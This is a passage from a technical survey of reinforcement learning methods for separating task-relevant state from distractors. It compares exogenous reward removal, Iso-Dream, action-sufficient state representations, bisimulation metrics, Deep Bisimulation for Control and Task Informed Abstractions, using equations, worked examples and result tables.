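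Keeping the best policy therefore depends on how well the model has split the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that a model fitted to the true process keeps all the useful information in $x$. This is correct if the fit is exact, but their training also penalises information in $x$, so an imperfect model could drop a small light that rarely matters in order to make $x$ smaller. IFactor's larger set is the more cautious choice here, because keeping the film uses some capacity, while losing the light makes the agent fail the task.

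### Removing a reward without removing the variable

A nuisance term added to the reward can leave the best policy unchanged but still make it hard to find. The television had this effect even on the agent trained on the simulator's state variables. Dietterich and colleagues had analysed this problem in 2018. Their method removes the exogenous part of the reward but keeps the exogenous variables available to the policy.

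Write $\xi$ for the exogenous state (they call it $x$) and $e$ for the rest. The reward is a sum $r_{exo}(\xi) + r_{end}(e, \xi, a)$. Their theorem says that the best achievable value with $h$ steps to go splits in the same way:

$$V(e, \xi; h) = V_{exo}(\xi; h) + V_{end}(e, \xi; h).$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and $r_{exo}$ can be moved outside the maximum because it doesn't depend on the action. With $h$ steps left, both $r_{exo}$ and the expected future value $V_{exo}(\xi'; h-1)$ can be moved outside, because actions don't affect $\xi'$ either. The terms left inside the maximum define an ordinary decision problem with reward $r_{end}$, and any policy that is optimal for it is optimal for the original problem.

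Unlike the $r_x$ of a Denoised MDP, $r_{end}$ may depend on the exogenous state $\xi$, which may also influence the next $e$. The exogenous state can therefore include factors such as slippery roads and traffic lights. But $V_{end}$ is still a function of $\xi$, so the theorem does not justify hiding $\xi$ from the policy.

The benefit is lower variance. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a fixed policy by averaging the returns of $N$ trial runs, and let $B$ be the return of a single run. By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

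$$N \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}[B]}{\delta \epsilon^2}.$$

If the exogenous reward contributes a variance of 9, the agent's own reward contributes 1, and the two are uncorrelated, removing the exogenous reward cuts this bound to a tenth. In general, removal lowers the bound exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}[B_{exo}] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_{exo}, B_{end}].$$

The condition fails only if the two returns move in opposite directions so strongly that the exogenous reward cancels at least as much variance as it adds.

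Dietterich and colleagues tried this on their mobile phone network, where customer demand is exogenous. The agent set the signal threshold at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. They built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Q-learning with the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, Q-learning with the full reward had made 73 per cent of the same improvement over the manufacturer's settings, and needed another 90 steps to catch up. Both agents saw the whole state, so the difference in speed came from the reward.

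A second experiment deliberately broke the variance condition, with a variance of 0.235 on the left and 0.388 on the right. As the theory predicts, an agent given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one given the full reward. But agents that had to estimate the split learned about as fast as the full-reward agent, apparently because the search found additional exogenous state that nobody had planned.

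To estimate the split, the method searches for directions in the state space whose next value is uncorrelated with the action and the rest of the state, given their current value. It then predicts the reward from these directions by linear regression and trains the agent on the part of the reward that the regression doesn't explain. A poor regression only loses some of the benefit, because subtracting any function of a truly exogenous state leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the agent does influence the supposedly exogenous directions, the subtraction can remove reward that the agent should pursue. The search can also miss non-linear influences, because it only tests for correlation. A 2023 extension introduced algorithms that provably recover the two parts when they are mixed linearly, and applied these algorithms while the agent was still learning.

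The direction of influence determines whether the variable itself can also be dropped. In the 2018 model, the exogenous part influences the endogenous part, which the agent is trying to steer. *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with its own model, in which the endogenous part influences the exogenous part only. An agent can ignore variables that are influenced by the rest of the state but affect neither it nor the reward, as with $z$ in a Denoised MDP.

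In stock control, an additive split may remove little. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) treats the stock on hand as the endogenous state and customer demand as the exogenous state. The reward combines sales revenue with the costs of holding stock or running out. Ten units on the shelf bring in revenue if ten customers come, but only holding costs if nobody does. The reward therefore depends on stock and demand jointly, and if today's demand helps to predict tomorrow's, the shop needs it to decide how much to order.

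An agent needs more data to learn when it keeps an exogenous variable. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) quantify this in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* using regret, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. If the agent exploits the exogenous structure, only the size of the exogenous state space appears in the leading terms of their regret bound, and they prove a matching lower bound. Dropping a film that only adds to reward could therefore greatly reduce the experience the agent needs. When demand or a traffic light has to be kept, some of the extra data is unavoidable.

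### What can be dropped without looking at reward?

Many methods learn a representation before they know the task, so they can't check whether a factor adds to reward or changes the best action. Rakelly and colleagues asked which of their training objectives are safe anyway. They compared three objectives based on mutual information, $I(X; Y)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $Z_t$ for the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the action, the objectives are:

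| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for every reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ | yes |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ | no |
| Inverse | $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | no |

"Sufficient" here means $Q^*$-sufficient. For all three objectives, the analysis assumes that the agent sees the full state, the data cover every state, and training finds the exact maximum. An objective that fails under these favorable conditions has no guarantee in practice either.

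The inverse objective favours representations from which a model can work out the action by comparing a state with a later one. In the counterexample, two states need opposite actions: $a_0$ leads to a reward from $s_0$, and $a_1$ leads to a reward from $s_1$. A representation that merges $s_0$ and $s_1$ still achieves the maximum of the objective, because the states that follow remain distinct and a model can work out the action from the merged state and its successor. But an agent using this representation can't tell which action to choose, and it earns 0.5 where the best policy earns 1.0.

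Rakelly and colleagues show that requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well isn't enough to fix this. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ give the same immediate reward, a representation that merges them still predicts that reward perfectly, and the difference between them appears only one step later. IFactor avoids this particular problem by using the whole future reward $R_t$ in place of $r_t$.

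Rakelly and colleagues then looked for the same failure in a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle sideways to catch falling fruit. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze them, and trained agents on the representations. With the inverse objective, agents learned more slowly and reached a lower return, and the fruit's position was hard to recover from the representation. In their driving example, a car trained this way might run a red light because it does not control the light's colour.

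The state-only objective has the opposite problem: it discards a variable that the agent controls completely. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action opens or closes the gripper, so under random play its current state does not help predict its future state. The objective therefore did not reward the encoder for recording the gripper's state, and predictions of that state from the representation were about as accurate as chance.

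Adding ten randomly coloured circles to the background at every step widened the gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives. The forward objective produced useful representations throughout. It can discard the circles because they are independent, unpredictable noise, but it can't discard a film whose frames play in order, because the film is predictable and some reward function might depend on it. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no representation sufficient for every task can contain less information than the smallest one that maximises the forward objective.

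If they are right, an agent that doesn't know its reward must either keep the film in its state or risk dropping the light. The exogenous block MDP methods of Efroni and colleagues avoid this choice by making an assumption about reward. Wang and colleagues note that this work deals only with distractors that are both uncontrollable and reward-irrelevant.

### Predicting what the agent can't control

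A driver's best action often depends on how likely the light is to change, as well as on its current colour. Suppose the car in the earlier example must commit one step before it reaches the junction, and the light keeps its colour with probability 0.95. Going after seeing green then gives an average reward of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 0.45$. If the probability is only 0.9, the average reward falls to −0.1, and waiting is better.

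*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in a world model that extends Dreamer with three branches. One predicts the controllable state $s$ from its previous value and the action, a second predicts the uncontrollable state $z$ only from its own past values, and a third stores the static background from the first few frames. (This $z$ corresponds more closely to $y$ than to $z$ in a Denoised MDP.) Each branch generates an image, and learned masks combine the three into the full image.

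Two features of the training push information into the correct branch. A small network infers the last action from two successive values of $s$, which encourages $s$ to record whatever the agent moves. The decoder also reconstructs the controllable part from a prediction of $s$ made without the new image, but reconstructs the uncontrollable part from a $z$ computed using that image. Pan and colleagues do this to prevent the action-conditioned branch from capturing nearly everything while the other branch learns almost nothing.

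The policy can use the result in two ways. If the uncontrollable part is just noise, it looks only at $s$. If that part matters, as in driving, the model first runs $z$ forward over a window of $\tau$ steps, which it can do without knowing what the agent will do. It then combines the forecasts with the agent's own state:

$$e_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s_t\, z_{t:t+\tau}^\top\big)\, z_{t:t+\tau} + s_t.$$

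The product inside the softmax scores how well each forecast matches the current $s_t$. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the policy receives the weighted average of the forecasts plus $s_t$. So a predicted car about to cross the agent's path could get more weight than one far behind.

The model computes the forecasts from the present and past of $z$, so they contain no information beyond what it already has about the present. A policy given only the current $z$ could in principle learn to make the same predictions internally. If the forecasts help, it is because the policy doesn't have to learn to make them.

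Pan and colleagues compared Iso-Dream with DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, on Control Suite tasks with moving video backgrounds. These are mean returns and standard deviations over three training runs, with five test episodes each:

| Task | DreamerV2 | Iso-Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 655 ± 47 | 911 ± 50 |
| Cheetah Run | 475 ± 159 | 659 ± 62 |
| Finger Spin | 755 ± 92 | 800 ± 59 |
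| Hopper Stand | 260 ± 366 | 746 ± 312 |

The improvement is clear on Walker Walk and small on Finger Spin. The Hopper scores vary too much for three runs to give a good estimate of the improvement there. The video in these tasks is noise by the method's own criterion, so the table is evidence that separating the background helps, but not that predicting it does. The more relevant test is the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles are the uncontrollable part. Pan and colleagues report that Iso-Dream outperformed earlier methods there too.

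In Iso-Dream, the designer uses prior knowledge of the task to choose whether the uncontrollable part matters. Choosing the noise setting for a road with traffic lights would recreate the blind driver who never does better than waiting. The model also assumes that $s$ and $z$ never influence each other, although the reward can depend on both. This assumption suits a traffic light on a timer, but not a driver who brakes when the agent cuts in, because a branch that never receives the agent's state or actions can't predict that reaction.

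## How do action-sufficient states differ from bisimulation?

In Iso-Dream, the designer decides whether the uncontrollable part of a scene matters. Action-sufficient state representations (ASRs) and bisimulation base that decision on reward, regardless of what the agent controls. An ASR drops whole variables that have no causal path to reward. Bisimulation merges states that lead to the same rewards, so it can also remove distinctions within a variable that does affect reward.

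### Selecting variables with a path to reward

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, start from a model of how hidden variables produce images and rewards:

$$o_t = f(D^{o} \odot s_t,\, e_t), \qquad r_t = g(D^{r} \odot s_{t-1},\, D^{ar} \odot a_{t-1},\, \epsilon_t),$$
$$s_{i,t} = h_i(D^{s}_i \odot s_{t-1},\, D^{as}_i \odot a_{t-1},\, \eta_{i,t}).$$

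The functions $f$, $g$ and $h_i$ generate the image, the reward and the $i$-th latent variable, and $e$, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise. Each $D$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a zero in a mask removes one arrow from the causal graph. If the entry of $D^r$ for the music in a car is zero, the music does not directly affect the reward.

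The selection works backwards from the reward. A variable belongs to the ASR if it has an arrow to the next reward or to a variable already in the ASR. In the five-variable driving graph, this rule selects the two cars first, then the rain, and leaves out the music and the train.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under the Markov condition and faithfulness, this is equivalent to a statistical test. A variable belongs to the ASR if and only if it depends on $R_{t+1}$, the discounted reward from the next step onwards, given the actions $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$ and the previous ASR, $s^{ASR}_{t-1}$. IFactor used almost the same test for reward-relevance a year later, so its set $s^r$ corresponds to the ASR. Neither set is truly minimal, since both contain a film that only adds to the reward.

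### Estimating the graph from images

In practice, the agent is not given the masks or the latent variables, so Huang and colleagues estimate both with a variational autoencoder, which encodes its input as a probability distribution over latent variables instead of a single code. Their autoencoder is sequential, with a recurrent network that carries forward information from earlier images, actions and rewards.

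Training adjusts the masks together with the rest of the network. It rewards the model for reconstructing the current image and predicting the next one, for predicting rewards, and for latent variables that follow the learned transition rule. One further term carries out the selection:

$$I(s^{ASR}_t; R_{t+1} \mid a_{t-1:t}, s^{ASR}_{t-1}) - I(s^{C}_t; R_{t+1} \mid a_{t-1:t}, s^{ASR}_{t-1}).$$

Here $s^C$ contains the variables outside the ASR. The term is large when the selected variables carry information about future reward and the others carry none. The method trains two networks to predict the same latent variables, but only one receives the future reward as input. The gap in their accuracy is used to estimate the mutual information. Penalties on the masks favour few arrows and few selected variables, and another penalty applies when the selection is inconsistent with the paths in the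 estimated graph.

For data from random actions, Huang and colleagues give a simpler version that measures how well the selected variables predict the action given the future reward. A random steering command does not depend on the shape of the road, but among the moments that led to high reward, left turns mostly coincide with left bends, so the road and the action become correlated.

The world model must still reconstruct the image from the whole latent state, including the variables that the ASR leaves out. The ASR therefore keeps the television in the background out of the policy's input, but the world model still uses capacity to reconstruct it.

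Whether the data reliably determine the masks is a separate question. For a linear version of the model, Huang and colleagues prove that the covariances in the recorded data determine the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. Their assumptions include random, independent actions and at least as many observed numbers as latent variables. A rotation can mix the car's speed with the volume of the music, and both mixed variables then have a path to reward. This result alone therefore doesn't justify selecting variables one by one, and the method relies on the sparsity penalties to favour an unmixed solution. Huang and colleagues left the non-linear case, which includes camera images, to future work.

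### CarRacing and VizDoom

In the driving game CarRacing, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes. It loses 0.1 points per frame and gains $1000/N$ points for each of the $N$ track tiles it visits. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs with random actions, fitted a model with 32 latent variables, and kept 21 of them. This number is partly a design choice, because they tuned the thresholds for dropping a variable and reported the setting that worked best.

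They then trained policies on the 21 variables, both with and without practice in the learned model. Both versions clearly beat the same model without the selection terms, which suggests that the selection itself helped. Their best average score was also 65 points above that of World Models, a 2018 agent that was the first known to solve the game. With natural video in the background, the scores after 2,000 training episodes were as follows, with standard errors:

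| Method | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Dreamer | 621 ± 124.5 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 803 ± 112.5 |
| ASR, without practice in the model | 938 ± 87.2 |
| ASR, with practice in the model | 954 ± 98.6 |

The ASR agents lead Dreamer by about twice the standard error of the difference. Their lead over Deep Bisimulation for Control is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The comparison also limited the other methods to 21 latent dimensions, whereas the ASR world model had 32 and only its policy was limited to 21.

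In the VizDoom task, the agent moves left or right to dodge fireballs and earns one point for each time step it survives. An agent that applied Q-learning to the ASRs survived about 400 steps longer than a recurrent Q-learning agent trained on the raw images. It also did much better than an agent whose model lacked the selection terms.

### Merging states instead of selecting variables

Bisimulation needs no list of variables. It is a relation between whole states, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to find it in a finite MDP. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ may share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

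$$R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(G \mid s_i, a) = P(G \mid s_j, a).$$

The algorithm starts with all states in one group. It splits a group whenever two of its states differ in reward or in their probability of reaching some group, and stops when no group needs splitting.

Suppose a robot holds a two-pin plug that fits its socket either way up. The plug can be in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and a logo on one side shows which way up it is. The robot can turn the plug a quarter turn clockwise or push it. Pushing leaves the orientation unchanged and earns 1 point if the pins line up with the socket, at 0° or 180°, and 0 points otherwise. A lamp in the room goes on and off at random. Each orientation can occur with the lamp on or off, so there are eight states.

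The ASR drops the lamp because it has no path to the reward, and keeps all four values of the orientation because it has an arrow to the reward. Bisimulation splits the eight states into an aligned group and a misaligned group, based on the rewards for pushing. Turning always leads to the other group and pushing always stays in the same one, so the algorithm makes no further splits. This leaves two states, compared with the ASR's four. Two are enough, because the best policy is to push when the pins line up and turn when they don't.

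Under Huang and colleagues' model, two states with the same ASR values have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities for their next ASR values, so they are always bisimilar. Exact bisimulation therefore never requires more distinctions than the ASR makes. It still keeps the additive film, because different frames give different rewards.

The advantage depends on how the variables describe the state. Suppose we replace the orientation with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the pins line up and one for whether the plug is in the second half of a full turn. The next alignment depends only on the current alignment and the action, so the second variable has no path to the reward. The ASR then drops it and matches bisimulation. An ASR can therefore change with the variables the encoder learns, while bisimulation groups states the same way under any description.

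Bisimulation can exploit only some symmetries, because it compares states under the same action. If the plug fitted only at 0° and the robot could turn it both ways, 90° and 270° would be mirror images that require opposite turns, so bisimulation would keep them apart. A related abstraction, the MDP homomorphism, can merge such states by matching each turn in one with the opposite turn in the other.

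### From groups to distances

Exact bisimulation is very sensitive to small differences. If pushing the plug in upside down earned 0.99 points instead of 1, the aligned group would split in two. Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from estimates, so tiny errors can separate states that behave alike. They replace the groups with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

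$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\,W_1(d)\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The Wasserstein distance $W_1(d)$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states at distance zero are bisimilar.

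With $c = 0.9$ and the original rewards, the distance between an aligned and a misaligned plug satisfies $d = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9d$, so it is 1. The distance between the two aligned orientations is 0. If the upside-down plug earns 0.99, the distance between the two aligned orientations rises only to 0.01, because $d = 0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9d$.

The metric also limits how far the best achievable values of two states can differ. If $c$ is at least as large as the discount $\gamma$, then

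$$|V^*(s_i) - V^*(s_j)| \le \frac{d(s_i, s_j)}{1-c}.$$

With a discount of 0.9, the limit for the two aligned orientations is $0.01/0.1 = 0.1$. Their values are 10 and 9.9, so they differ by exactly the limit.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Neither the maximum over all actions nor the exact Wasserstein distance is practical for camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, therefore train an encoder $\phi$ so that distances between latent states approximate a simpler version of the metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), draws recorded steps, pairs each with another at random, and minimises

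$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

$z = \phi(s)$ is the latent state, and a bar means that this term does not adjust the encoder. The learned transition model $\hat P$ predicts a normal distribution over next latent states, for which the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ has a simple formula. If two frames show a walker in the same pose in front of different videos, and the agent acts the same way in both, their rewards and predicted futures are similar, so the loss pulls their latent states together. No decoder reconstructs the image, so this loss does not push the encoder to keep information about the video.

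DBC simultaneously trains the policy using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns action values and a policy without planning in a model. It also uses the errors in the value estimates to update the encoder.

On Control Suite tasks with plain backgrounds, a reconstruction method generally performed best. With natural video in the background, DBC did substantially better than the reconstruction and contrastive methods. In a highway simulation with 20 other vehicles, DBC drove 179 metres per episode on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that learns to predict rewards and its own next latent state. However, DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP, scoring 2,673 against 1,958 on the simulator's impact measure.

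The theory behind DBC guarantees little at realistic settings. If an encoder merges states within a distance $\epsilon$, the optimal value in the reduced problem differs from the true optimal value by at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$. With $\gamma = c = 0.99$, this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

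### What each needs to know about reward

The ASR definition depends only on which variables have a path to the reward, while bisimulation depends on the size of the reward for every state and action. Bisimulation therefore gives a more compact representation for one task, but that representation is less likely to still work when the task changes. If the robot's new task is to insert the plug with the logo facing up, the ASR with four orientations still contains what the robot needs, but the two bisimulation groups don't because they merged 0° and 180°.

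A theorem by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues seems to rule out this failure, but its proof is too weak to do so. The theorem states that a bisimulation representation encodes all causal ancestors of the reward (every variable with a causal path to it), and so generalises to new rewards that depend on the same ancestors. This would require every relevant change in an ancestor to change the distance between states, but the proof shows only that changing an ancestor *can* change the distance. The plug's orientation, for example, is an ancestor of both rewards, yet two states that differ by a half turn are at distance zero under the original reward. In the same group's experiments, an encoder trained on walking did support new policies for standing and running, which is encouraging for closely related tasks.

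Learning either representation also requires data in which the reward varies. If random driving never earned or lost any reward, every variable would be independent of future reward and the ASR test would select none. The full latent state would still contain the information, because the model has to reconstruct the images. The selection could therefore be repeated once rewards appeared, which is not possible with DBC because it keeps no such full state.

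### Why the current policy weakens the guarantee

DBC compares the actions the agent took instead of taking the maximum over all actions. In place of the original metric, it approximates one that depends on the policy $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(s_i, s_j) = (1-c)\,|r^\pi_{s_i} - r^\pi_{s_j}| + c\,W_1(d^\pi)\big(P^\pi_{s_i}, P^\pi_{s_j}\big),$$

where $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the average reward and the next-state probabilities under $\pi$. Suppose the robot has so far only turned the plug and never pushed it. Every reward is then zero, and the formula reduces to $d^\pi = 0.9\,d^\pi$, so every distance is zero. An encoder that matched these distances would merge all eight states, and the robot could no longer tell when to push.

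*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) identifies this collapse as a risk whenever rewards are sparse or vary little under the current policy. The collapse also undermines DBC's convergence proof, which assumes that the policy keeps improving. A policy can't be relied on to improve if its encoder has merged states it needs to tell apart, so that assumption depends partly on the encoder. Even without a collapse, each change of policy changes the target distances.

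*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proposes replacing the difference between observed rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. Because the predictor's errors vary, the expected distances among zero-reward states stay above zero, which prevents a complete collapse. However, distances that come from prediction errors need not reflect what matters for the task.

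A policy that reacts to a distractor causes the opposite problem. Suppose two actions are equally good overall, but one gives its reward immediately and the other gives it later, and the agent picks the first when the film behind it is dark and the second when it is bright. The policy is optimal, yet its immediate reward differs between dark and bright frames, so $d^\pi$ separates them. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) gives this kind of counterexample and proves that the original metric has no such problem in an exogenous block MDP whose reward ignores the exogenous state. If two observations share the task-relevant state, each action earns the same reward from both, and one can pair their possible successors so that each pair also shares a task-relevant state. When the metric is computed iteratively, starting with all distances at zero, the distance between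 the two observations therefore stays at zero. The policy-dependent metric has the same property only if the policy ignores the distractor.

Sampling adds another error. If the agent chooses at random between an action worth 1 point and another worth 0, two recorded visits to the same state differ in reward half the time, so the average difference is 0.5 although the true distance is 0. RAP, a successor to DBC, corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the variance that comes from the agent's choice of actions.

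### Does matching the distances help?

Most earlier tests reported only returns and combined the distance loss with several other training signals. Luo and colleagues separated the effects of these signals in a much larger study. They compared DBC and four successors (DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP) with plain SAC and DeepMDP. Their 370 configurations covered 20 Control Suite tasks with the simulator's state variables as input and 14 with images, under different kinds and strengths of noise. The distractions included random numbers added to the state, a random linear mixture of state and noise, photographs, grey or coloured video, and backgrounds in which each pixel changed independently.

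To measure how well an encoder removes noise, they take an observation and compare its latent state with two kinds of partner. A positive partner has the same task-relevant state but different noise, while a negative partner is a random observation from the same policy. If $Pos$ and $Neg$ are the average latent distances to each kind, the denoising factor is

$$DF = \frac{Neg - Pos}{Neg + Pos}.$$

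For example, if positive partners are 1 unit away on average and negative partners are 3 units away, the factor is 0.5. An encoder that ignores noise completely scores 1, but so does one that records a single joint angle and discards every other useful variable. The factor is therefore informative only alongside the return.

SimSR performed best overall on state-variable tasks, and RAP performed best on most image tasks. DBC came last throughout, while SAC and DeepMDP, which use no distance loss, did well. For these two baselines, the grey video backgrounds common in earlier work were barely harder than plain ones. Independent pixel noise was the hardest image setting, although static had been the mildest distraction for Dreamer in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

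The success of the best methods turned out to have other sources. RAP's published settings give the angle between two latent vectors a weight of only one millionth in its distance, which, as Luo and colleagues note, almost switches off metric learning. SimSR depends heavily on a self-prediction loss, which trains the encoder so that the current latent state and action predict the next latent state. SimSR also scales every latent vector to the same length. DeepMDP already has the self-prediction loss, so Luo and colleagues gave it layer normalisation, a similar rescaling of the encoder's output. These are the mean returns on six state-variable tasks:

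| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with layer normalisation | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 929 | 995 | 1000 |
| Finger Turn Easy | 327 | 955 | 927 |
| Walker Run | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped Run | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Hopper Hop | 31 | 195 | 234 |

With normalisation as the only change, DeepMDP roughly matched SimSR without any distance loss, but DBC with normalisation still scored below 100 on Finger Turn Hard.

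A more direct test on the same six tasks kept the policy's training from influencing the result. A SAC agent learned with its own encoder and collected the data, while a separate encoder learned from that data using only the distance loss. The separate encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained with the self-prediction loss alone. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor. Luo and colleagues conclude that the distance loss contributes little by itself, and that most of the gains come from self-prediction and normalisation.

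This result is evidence against matching distances more than against bisimulation as a goal. DeepMDP's two losses, for predicting the reward and the next latent state, correspond to the two conditions that define bisimulation, so the strongest baseline aims for the same abstraction without matching distances. The study is also limited to continuous control with SAC, and its five metric methods date from 2020 to 2022, before newer ones such as VIBES, a variational bisimulation method by Freed and colleagues. The study did not test ASRs, but DBC was the weakest of the five methods, so the ASR agents' small lead over it in CarRacing is poor evidence that selecting variables works better than merging states.

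## How is a world model trained to keep the groups apart?

Unlike DeepMDP and the bisimulation methods, a world model with an image decoder has to represent the film on the television. Three designs from 2021 to 2023 give such a model a separate part of the latent state for the film, which the policy never uses. The film and the robot arm aren't labeled, so the model has to learn which part should represent each.

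### Task Informed Abstractions

Fu and colleagues split Dreamer's world model into a task model with latent state $s^+$ and a distractor model with latent state $s^-$. Each model predicts its own next state from its previous state and the action. The task model maximises

$$\sum_t \Big[\ln q(o_t \mid s^+_t, s^-_t) + \ln q(r_t \mid s^+_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^+_t\Big],$$

and the distractor model maximises

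$$\sum_t \Big[\ln q(o_t \mid s^+_t, s^-_t) + \lambda_O \ln q(o_t \mid s^-_t) - \lambda_R \max_q \ln q(r_t \mid s^-_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}^-_t\Big].$$

$\mathrm{KL}^+$ and $\mathrm{KL}^-$ are Dreamer's KL term, computed separately for each model. Both models help reconstruct the image, but only the task model learns to predict reward.

The term with $\lambda_R$ is adversarial. A small network trains to predict the reward from $s^-$, while the distractor model trains to make that prediction fail. If $s^-$ encodes the speed of the cheetah's legs, the network can use it to predict the reward. The penalty then trains the distractor model to remove that information, so the task model has to reconstruct the legs.

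The distractor model can satisfy this penalty trivially by encoding nothing, because it then contains no information about reward. That leaves the task model to reconstruct the whole image, including the film. The term with $\lambda_O$ prevents this by training the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself, through an extra decoder.

Training can fail if the two weights are out of balance. If $\lambda_O$ is too large, the distractor model captures the whole image, and the policy loses the information it needs about the cheetah. The policy then acts almost at random and earns almost random rewards, so the adversarial term has no signal to correct the mistake. If $\lambda_O$ is too small, the distractor model captures nothing and the method reduces to a smaller Dreamer. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a large $\lambda_R$ and raising $\lambda_O$ slowly.

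They compared the method with Dreamer on Control Suite tasks with driving videos in the background. Both methods had about 10 million parameters in total, so each of the two models was half the size of Dreamer's. These are mean returns and standard deviations, with five runs per method:

| Task | Dreamer | Task Informed Abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper Stand | 184 ± 162 | 596 ± 234 |
| Walker Run | 520 ± 84 | 625 ± 65 |
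| Cheetah Run | 326 ± 97 | 557 ± 168 |

Significance tests after a million steps gave p-values of 0.014 for Hopper, 0.052 for Walker and 0.061 for Cheetah, so only the Hopper result was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Much of the spread in results came from the videos, since each run drew a video only about 1,000 times from a set of 737. When the researchers used 16 videos on Cheetah Run, the spread shrank and the lead over Dreamer became clear.

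With static in the background, the advantage disappeared and Dreamer scored slightly higher on all three tasks, probably because static leaves little for the distractor model to take over.

Fu and colleagues also tested six Atari games, whose original images contain irrelevant detail. With one setting for all six games, the method did substantially better than DreamerV2. However, its task model was as large as DreamerV2's, at 20 million parameters, and its distractor model added another 12 million, so some of the gain could come from the extra parameters.

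### Why a mask can't represent a shaking camera

The two models each draw a full image, $\hat o^+$ and $\hat o^-$. A learned mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, blends them:

$$\hat o = M \odot \hat o^+ + (1 - M) \odot \hat o^-.$$

When an image shows a cheetah in front of a film, the mask can be close to 1 on the cheetah's body and close to 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a robot's gripper appears in column 40 of the image when the camera is steady, and in column 43 after the camera shifts. The mask can only blend the two images' colours at the same pixel, so it can't shift the gripper sideways. The gripper's colour in column 43 must therefore come from one of the two images. If it comes from $\hat o^+$, the task model must track the camera, and if from $\hat o^-$, the distractor model must track the gripper.

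Wang and colleagues identify two more cases that this design handles badly. In their sensor-noise tests, the brightness of the video affects the reward, so the adversarial term pushes that brightness out of $s^-$ and into the state that the policy uses. In Reacher Easy, the reward depends on the arm's distance from the ball, which is hard to predict from the arm's position alone, so the adversarial term may do little to keep the arm out of $s^-$. When they trained the method on this task with video backgrounds, it failed to separate the arm from the background.

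### Penalising the information in $x$

Denoised MDPs use a single decoder that reads all the latent variables together. It can draw the gripper in its shifted position even if the arm's joint angles are in $x$ and the camera's position is in $y$. The separation comes from the transition models:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad p(y_t \mid y_{t-1}), \qquad p(z_t \mid x_t, y_t, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

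Two more networks predict $r_x$ from $x$ and $r_y$ from $y$. The agent observes only the total reward, but the two parts are modeled as independent and normally distributed, so their sum is also normal and can be compared directly with the observed reward during training.

These transitions alone don't determine which group holds the film. The transition for $x$ receives the action but doesn't have to depend on it, so $x$ can hold the film as well as the arm. A model that does this and leaves $y$ and $z$ empty discards nothing, but it can predict the images and rewards just as well as one that puts the film in $y$.

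Among the models that fit, Wang and colleagues therefore look for the one whose $x$ reveals least about the observations, as measured by the mutual information $I(x; o \mid a)$ over a whole sequence. They estimate it with a quantity that the training loss already contains:

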